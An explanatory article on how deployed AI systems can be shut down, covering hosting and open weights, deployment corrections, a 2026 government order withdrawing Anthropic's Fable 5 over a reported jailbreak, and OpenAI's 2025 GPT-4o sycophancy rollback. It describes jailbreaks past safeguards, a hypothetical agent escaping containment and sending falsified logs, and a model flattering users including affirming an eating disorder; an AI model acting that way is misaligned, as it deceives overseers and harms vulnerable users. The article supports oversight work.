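# How governments can stop a harmful AI system already in use

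## What it takes to stop an AI system in use

An AI system is in use, or deployed, once people outside the team that built it can run it. Developers test their models before that point, but tests miss things. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons, including that some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other software or with people determined to misuse it, and that researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a model months after its release. A government may therefore have to deal with a harmful system that passed its tests and already has paying customers.

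Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. American policymakers have recently proposed something similar for AI, called a "kill switch", and some proposals would let officials order its use. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 piece from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) ask what such a switch would be in practice. The name is a little misleading, because there may be no single switch that stops every copy of a model. A refinery stands in one place under one operator, whereas a popular AI model runs as many copies, often in buildings that belong to different companies.

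### Where a deployed model runs

Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model, a process called inference. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text travels over the internet to a server that holds the weights, and the server computes a reply and sends it back. Other companies' software sends requests and receives replies through an interface called an API, using a credential, such as a key or password, to prove that it may use the service.

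A hosted model is one that people reach in this way while the developer or a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, keeps the weights. Users have no copy of the model. If the developer runs the service, it can refuse a single request, cancel one user's key or shut the service down, which ends access through that service for everyone. The owner of the servers can often do this too, although contracts and technical permissions may limit its control. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that most deployments, particularly large ones, ran on cloud providers' machines.

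Cloud providers also resell models, which makes it harder to tell who can shut a model down. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Anthropic's Claude models through two services. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* lists Anthropic as the operator of the first and AWS as the operator of the second, Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock keeps each developer's models in dedicated accounts, and according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developers cannot access those accounts. Microsoft similarly says that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, where they do not interact with services that OpenAI operates. If OpenAI switched off its own API, the Azure copies would presumably keep running until Microsoft shut them down too, though a contract may oblige Microsoft to do so.

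According to Anthropic's documentation, customers can run work on more than one of these platforms and "fail over" between them, moving to the second when the first goes down. Engineers want this for reliability, but during a shutdown, software cut off at one provider may keep running at the next.

Some customers install the model on their own networks. The US military runs Claude on classified networks, and in April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot manipulate the model once it is there, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also said in the filing that it had no visibility into the deployed system and no kill switch for it. Anthropic had a strong incentive to say so, since it was fighting a Pentagon designation meant to guard against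 sabotage of national security systems. But the claim fits the way such installations work, because whoever runs a closed network decides what runs on it.

Open-weight models are the extreme case, because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, copy and alter. An AWS guide for companies that want to restrict R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that a copy of the model runs independently of DeepSeek's data collection systems. The guide offers controls that block R1 where staff use it through AWS's managed AI services, but these don't block copies that staff import themselves or run directly on rented servers. So a ban on an open model can miss some copies even inside one company's cloud account. Each copy keeps running until the person running it or the owner of the machine stops it.

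### Legal authority and operational capacity

To stop an AI system, a government needs the legal authority to order it and someone with operational capacity, meaning the practical ability to make the system stop. Having the authority does not guarantee that anyone has the capacity. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that the order became a shutdown for everyone because the company could not verify nationality at scale.

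A utility can physically disconnect a data centre from the grid, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could get this done quickly within the law. The paper places disconnection last on its ladder of responses in any case.

Private firms can often act without an official's order. Microsoft's terms, for instance, let it slow down or suspend a customer's account where it detects abuse. Firms are therefore the quickest way to stop a system, but a government without a usable legal power depends on their willingness to act.

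### From blocking one user to full shutdown

A developer can stop part of a system and leave the rest running. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, coined the term "deployment corrections" for the restrictions that a developer can place on a model after release. They drew on an earlier list of safety controls by other researchers and sorted the restrictions into five groups. They name some of the drawbacks in the right-hand column below; the rest follow from how each measure works.

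| Correction | What the developer does | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocks a person, group or network address, or admits only an approved list | Little, if the block hits the right account; an approved list shuts out everybody else |
| Access frequency limits | Caps the number of prompts, automated calls, users or applications | Speed and volume; automated tools may stall partway through a job |
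| Capability or feature restrictions | Filters outputs, switches off customer retraining, or shortens the text a model can handle at once | Long prompts stop working, and filters can catch harmless requests |
| Use case restrictions | Bars high-stakes uses, or stops the model from browsing the web and using other tools | Products built on the barred use |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts power to its servers or destroys it | Everything that depended on the model |

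A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company learns that political operatives are using AI agents built on its model to run a destabilisation campaign. Agents act through tools and accounts with little human direction at each step. The company brings back an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. Ordinary users are capped for several months while the company identifies the culprits. In another scenario, the attackers' tools are good enough to hijack approved accounts, so the company withdraws the model from everyone.

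Full withdrawal is far more disruptive than the other measures. It can break customers' applications, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cause deaths or serious economic damage. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, but those withdrawals were easier because nobody had built much on either system yet. A company whose model has been on sale for a year has more to lose, including customers who may leave for a less cautious rival, and the researchers worry that this will make companies hesitate.

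The paper proposes arranging fallbacks in advance and writing them into contracts. A customer might switch to an earlier version of the model (a rollback), ordinary software or a human operator. This seems right but incomplete, because much of the work falls on customers, who gain nothing from a backup until an outage, and the paper acknowledges that some will build inadequate ones. It also says that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, the AI should have a smaller role from the start rather than a fallback.

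These measures work only if somebody still controls access to the system. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them, though they suggest cloud providers might be able to identify and shut down copies running on their machines.

### Levels of intervention and their owners

The 2023 paper is written mainly for developers. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for policymakers three years later, divide the work of stopping a system among many more organisations. They describe "intervention levels" that range from the chips and buildings a model needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", whoever has technical control at that level and can carry out a shutdown order. The intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

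Measures at the same level can be mild or drastic. A network's owner can temporarily block one address or disconnect a great many, and a data centre's owner can shut down one chip or the whole site.

The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, a firm can filter the criminal's network address, cut off API access or block the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. An agent that has escaped a closed environment without its operator noticing is harder to stop, and may require owners to coordinate several broad measures at once. These measures do more collateral damage, but Feldgoise and colleagues think a serious enough incident may justify it.

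Before anyone can carry out an order, somebody has to answer the questions listed in the CSET piece: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive measure or combination of measures to halt it is, who controls it and how officials can reach them, and how anyone will verify that it worked.

The answer to each of these questions depends on the one before. Suppose investigators know only that a harmful agent runs on Claude. Until they learn whether its requests go to Anthropic's own service or to Bedrock, they do not know which company to call. They also cannot ask for the narrow measure, cancelling one customer's key, because they have not identified the customer. The only option left is to withdraw the model everywhere, so not knowing the origin of an incident makes the response broader as well as slower.

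### Containment time

The CSET questions say what has to happen and leave open how long it takes. To compare cases on that point, this reference uses a measure of its own, containment time, which is not an established term in the field:

containment time = detection + tracing + decision + action + verification

Detection lasts from the first harm until someone who could respond notices it. Tracing lasts until they know which system is responsible and who controls it. Decision lasts until someone with the power to choose a measure has chosen one, and action lasts until that measure takes effect. Verification lasts until someone has confirmed that the harm has stopped. If they find a surviving copy, the earlier stages begin again. The stages can overlap in practice, so treating the total time as their sum is a simplification.

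In an invented case, a criminal group rents access to a hosted model and uses it to run an agent that breaks into the networks of three companies a day. Nobody notices for eight days (192 hours). Investigators then need 30 hours to trace the intrusions to a particular model and account, officials and the provider take 12 hours to agree on a measure, and the provider takes 6 hours to apply it. By then, ten days have passed and the agent has broken into 30 companies. Checks take another 24 hours to confirm that the intrusions have ended, so the containment time is 264 hours, or 11 days.

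If the provider's switch worked in 6 minutes instead of 6 hours, containment time would fall by roughly 2 per cent, to about 258 hours, and the agent would still break into 29 companies. If the provider kept its slow switch but somebody noticed the intrusions after four days rather than eight, containment time would fall to 168 hours and the number of companies to 18. Other figures would give other percentages, but a faster switch can never save more time than the old one took.

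It is realistic to assume slow detection, partly because the firm that can shut the system off may see little of what customers do with it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks under a "zero operator access" model, which keeps the provider's staff away from customers' data except in limited circumstances. Microsoft lets its employees review samples that its monitoring has flagged, but customers can apply to be exempt from that review. Customers have good reasons to want such privacy, but it leaves more of the detection to software. Colgan and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which an agent breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while sending falsified logs to the firm that runs it.

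A fast switch matters most where the harm is quick and obvious. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues use this example to show why some responses have to be automatic. At that speed, deciding what to do is as much of a problem as doing it. In one of their scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. An automatic limit suspends most access, and by five the security team has worked out that it is dealing with a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows a written playbook and shuts the model down without further permission. Rules like these can save hours, but a limit set too low will sometimes cut off a harmless system and everyone relying on it.

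## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models three days after their release. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call it the first time Washington had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. The models should have been among the easiest AI systems to stop, because they were hosted and their developer was a known American company willing to obey a legal order.

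Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had warned in April that its first Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It shared that model only with selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers found the flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of these partners and released Fable 5 to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied.

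### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. The company says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a seller of its models, were testing Fable 5 that week. They found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic promptly.

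Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. But another source told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

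On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss a response. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof".

The two sides disagree about what happened over the next few hours. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. People close to Anthropic say that officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon, and at 1pm gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not explain. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Amodei joined three calls with about half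 a dozen senior officials and argued that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than one that defeated all the safeguards, but he did not persuade them. The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30pm with both models still online.

The legal order came almost three hours later, at 5:21pm Eastern time according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply. Anthropic had refused the earlier demand, which had no legal force, but it obeyed the order under protest, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10pm.

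### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order required a licence for foreign nationals to access the models but left Americans free to use them. Under US export law, whether access requires a licence depends on a person's legal status as well as their location. The "deemed export" rule counts sharing controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil as an export to that foreigner's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, but not a French colleague with permanent residence. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that barring such staff from a model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

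Anthropic already refused service to users in China, but blocking a country is much simpler than sorting users by citizenship. The company said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Checking nationality was even harder for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the restriction could reach any internal tool or AI agent that passes a foreign employee's request to the models. Anthropic would presumably see the customer's credential but have no information about the employee. Because any mistake could bring penalties, the company cut off all users.

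More warning might have allowed a narrower restriction. Two weeks later, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Because officials approved whole organisations, nobody had to check individual passports. This could work for Mythos 5, which had few users, all already known to Anthropic, but it would have been little use for Fable 5, which Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

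### The copies at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft

Anthropic could switch off its own service directly, but AWS operates Amazon Bedrock, so Anthropic had to ask AWS to remove the models there. At 9:26pm, four hours and five minutes after the letter arrived, AWS posted a status message saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on a site that tracks outages, preserves the message.

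Vercel, which resells access to many developers' models through one gateway, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, it told them that it did not know if or when the model would return. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform and its coding assistant GitHub Copilot lost the model too, and that sessions already running began to fail. There is less evidence about Google. On 30 June Anthropic promised to "re-enable access" on Google Cloud along with the other two, which implies that Google had cut off the model but doesn't show when it did so.

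The government had written only to Anthropic, which passed the instruction on to its distributors. They had good reason to comply, because they wanted to keep Anthropic as a supplier and one of them, Amazon, had raised the alarm in the first place. If a distributor had refused, Commerce would presumably have needed a second letter and more time.

Containment time is measured from the first harm, but Anthropic said nobody had told it of a jailbreak of Fable 5 with a harmful result, so here it can only be measured from Amazon's warning on Thursday. The warning named the model, so tracing took no time. Officials then took about a day to decide, and Anthropic and its distributors took a little over four and a half hours to act. Nearly half of the nine hours between the 1pm call and the shutdown passed before any legal order existed. If the danger had been as urgent as officials believed, issuing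 the order earlier would have helped about as much as a faster shutdown.

### The dispute over the evidence

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter. The government's case has to be pieced together from anonymous officials' comments, testimony to Congress in July, and public posts by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had earlier led the administration's AI policy.

Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted by Rozenshtein) and that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated it. An administration official told Axios that the government was not treating other companies' models the same way because only models at the level of Mythos or above were national security threats. The official said these models should go through the administration first, so that the government could check that its own defences were ready.

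Officials were at least as unhappy with how Anthropic reacted. Sacks said Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

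Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further reason for the order that had little to do with Fable 5: officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Trust between the government and Anthropic had been declining for weeks. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, recount that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked, and a spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access in the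 talks about the jailbreak.

This last reason explains the order better than the jailbreak does. Export controls are a natural response to the fear that a foreign state will get hold of a technology, but an odd one to a faulty safeguard, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as well as foreign ones. The order as written would have left American criminals with access. It dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic had no way to cut off just the users it covered.

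In response to the jailbreak claim, Anthropic said that the model had done nothing special. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Over the next two weeks it reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, and tested whether other models could produce the same results. It found that many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

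Anthropic had a large financial stake in this result and chose the tests, but some outside opinion supports it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report Anthropic shared with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That seems to conflict with the testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he pointed to CAISI when members asked who does such evaluations.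 The two statements can both be true, since safeguards that are strong overall may still have one serious flaw.

Anthropic seems to be right about the contents of Amazon's report. The tests provide less evidence about the wider worry, which was what else a bypass might unlock in a model that Anthropic itself called better at hacking than any other. Anthropic replies that this technique unlocked only probably harmless requests that its safeguards block as a precaution, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that gets past all the safeguards. It also said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks to succeed, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks and stop them one by one.

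If Anthropic's tests are right, the abilities shown in the report were still available after the shutdown. Anyone who wanted them could use GPT-5.5 that same evening, or run a copy of Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department could not recall by letter.

### The fix and the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the two sides were at an impasse. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that a co-founder, Tom Brown, later met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei stayed away, which made the talks easier.

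Anthropic's technical remedy was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model from answering when a request or reply looks dangerous. Anthropic says the new one blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that any answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

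The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already complained about Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic had set to err heavily on the side of refusing.

The filter, a capability restriction in O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, left the model available to nearly everyone. But Anthropic needed time to build it, and with a 90-minute deadline, removal was the only realistic option. Nobody outside the talks can say whether Anthropic would have offered a temporary pause if officials had proposed better terms or allowed more than an afternoon.

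Mythos 5 came back first. It had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could decide exactly who used it. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for the organisations on his list and for Anthropic's foreign employees, while keeping the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

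It took an evening to turn the models off and more than 18 days to turn Fable 5 back on. Foreign nationals regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, and Anthropic did not mention nationality checks in its account of the fix. The licence requirement had worked as leverage to get a safeguard changed, and Commerce dropped it once the change was made. Anthropic also promised the government closer cooperation on future models.

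### What it cost customers and defenders

Customers lost access to Fable 5 after three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had a fallback. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for tools that called Fable 5 indirectly, including any set to adopt Anthropic's latest model automatically, and to check their contracts and data rules before switching to another model.

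People who defend computer systems complained the loudest, because the Glasswing partners had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that attackers would keep using whatever tools they had while defenders obeyed the rules. "While defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not," Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, wrote in an email quoted in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

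The argument is strong where attackers already have something comparable, as Anthropic's tests suggest they did for the tasks in Amazon's report. It is weaker for the most advanced abilities of Mythos 5. If no attacker had those abilities, restricting access to them would have given defenders some time, but only if defenders could still use the model. Defenders lost access for two weeks, which the order of 26 June partly corrected.

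The effects spread beyond Anthropic's customers. In Europe, the shutdown prompted talk of a "wake-up call", according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The think tank CEPA argued that the episode had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. In the United States, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved, and OpenAI did so without needing a letter.

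### Complaints that the order was ad hoc

Commerce could act in a day because it used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once and need no public consultation. The department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed this letter and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve the letters.

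Many critics accepted that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous model but objected to how the government did it. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that things felt "very ad hoc". Amazon took its warning to the Treasury Secretary, who has no formal role in export control, because he was already dealing with big banks' use of Mythos. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out that the White House had chosen a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models only ten days earlier. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asked whether the government could now shut down an American lab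 whenever anyone claimed to have found a flaw.

Sacks defended the order as a reluctant last resort, and a White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied". Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argued that government, despite its present limits, should have the final say over AI because the referee in any sport must be separate from the players.

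The government had some reason to act quickly. If the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks believed, a week of consultation between departments would have prolonged the danger. But improvising also caused delay, because the two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was and spent Friday afternoon arguing about it by telephone while the model stayed online. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. On the night of the shutdown, the company had already said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

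The order's legal basis was also weaker than its quick result suggests. Rozenshtein thought the framework at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology to a foreign person. A Fable 5 user receives answers but never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department's own past guidance held that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

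The department could argue that users might copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this is weak, because the same rules exempt ordinary compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer. It also notes that one provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a few named countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

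A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June. Anthropic complied with the order before arguing against it. A developer that chose to challenge the order in court would have had a respectable case, and could have asked a judge to suspend it before switching anything off.

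## How fast a developer can withdraw its own model: the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because a government ordered it to. A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a model without any order. Its case shows roughly how long withdrawal takes when a developer controls the servers and wants to act. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their ideas, including bad ones. Five days after starting the release, OpenAI had put everyone back on an earlier version.

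### Warnings before the release

OpenAI published a short apology, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and explained what had gone wrong in training. Late in training, OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

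The update did well in automated tests. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who liked it and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. However, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

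OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers released the update because its metrics were good, even though some colleagues were uneasy about it. OpenAI later said the decision was "the wrong call".

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, the date that it and most reports give. Users complained right away. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

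OpenAI watched the feedback for two days. On Sunday 27 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged the problem, and late that night the company applied a stopgap by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Changing this text is much quicker than a rollback because it doesn't involve changing the model's weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem. The update was a new set of weights (Interconnects, 2025), so the new prompt could only reduce the flattery until OpenAI restored the old weights.

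OpenAI began the rollback on Monday 28 April and finished it in about 24 hours. Altman posted the next day that it had started "last night" and that free users were already back on the earlier version, with paying users to follow (post reproduced in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update*, 2025). Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that OpenAI had switched everyone by late Tuesday.

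OpenAI traced the problem to the update almost immediately, because the complaints began right after the update and concerned a model that the company ran itself. About three days passed between the start of the release and the stopgap, and OpenAI spent most of that time detecting the problem. The rollback took only about a fifth of the total time from the start of the release to the end of the rollback.

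### How a rollback works

OpenAI has said little about how it carried out the rollback, but large online services handle rollbacks in broadly similar ways. Preparation begins with a staged release, in which the operator sends perhaps 1 per cent of requests to the new version and raises the share while watching for problems. If something breaks early, few people are affected and the operator can easily return their requests to the old version. Staging works well for catching crashes and error messages but badly for catching flattery, because users in the trial rate flattering answers highly.

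Software called a router decides which server handles each request. To roll back, engineers set the router to send requests to servers running the earlier version. This can take minutes if such servers are available. A server can answer promptly only if it already holds the model's weights in memory. Because the chips are too expensive to leave idle for long, an operator that has moved all its traffic to a new version may well have reassigned the old version's servers to the new one.

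In that case, engineers have to take servers out of use in batches, let them finish the replies in progress, load the old weights and put the servers back into service. If a service has 1,000 servers, can spare 50 at a time without slowing down, and needs an hour for each batch, the rollback takes 20 hours. Keeping a full set of servers loaded with the old version would cut this to minutes but require twice as many servers. A cheaper compromise is to keep the old version loaded on a few servers and accept a slow or restricted service while engineers reload the rest.

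The old version also has to work with whatever has changed around it, such as the system prompt, the safety filters and the model's tools. OpenAI said the rollback took 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

So OpenAI needed a day to replace the model without interrupting ChatGPT. Blocking the model would presumably have been faster, since no replacement has to be ready. Anthropic and its distributors removed Fable 5 in under five hours. OpenAI judged that the model's flattery did not justify an interruption, which was reasonable given what it knew that weekend.

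### The earlier version had the same fault

Before a developer returns to an old version, somebody should check that it does not have the same problem. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman had said so on Sunday, when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further.

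There were signs of trouble before the April update existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The reporters later identified almost 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine went into hospital. Nobody can attribute all these cases to one version of the model, and at least one of the conversations began in March.

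OpenAI was poorly placed to notice such cases. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Complaints about the April update came from users who found its flattery ridiculous. Users who believed the flattery were more at risk, but had no reason to complain.

How long containment took therefore depends on how the harm is defined. OpenAI withdrew the April update in five days. But if the harm is a chatbot that encourages delusions, it lasted from at least March until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

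### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 arrived, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had relied on it for creative work, and others treated it as a friend. One user, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, said it had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* dates the model's return for paying subscribers to 9 August. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies.

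A researcher at Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest movement. About 27 per cent showed clear emotional attachment, according to The Decoder. This suggests that much of the resistance had other causes, such as disrupted work, though posts from people who were already protesting are weak evidence about ordinary users.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, and it brought the old model back even though it had a safer replacement ready. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. O'Brien and colleagues had worried in 2023 that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model for fear of losing customers.

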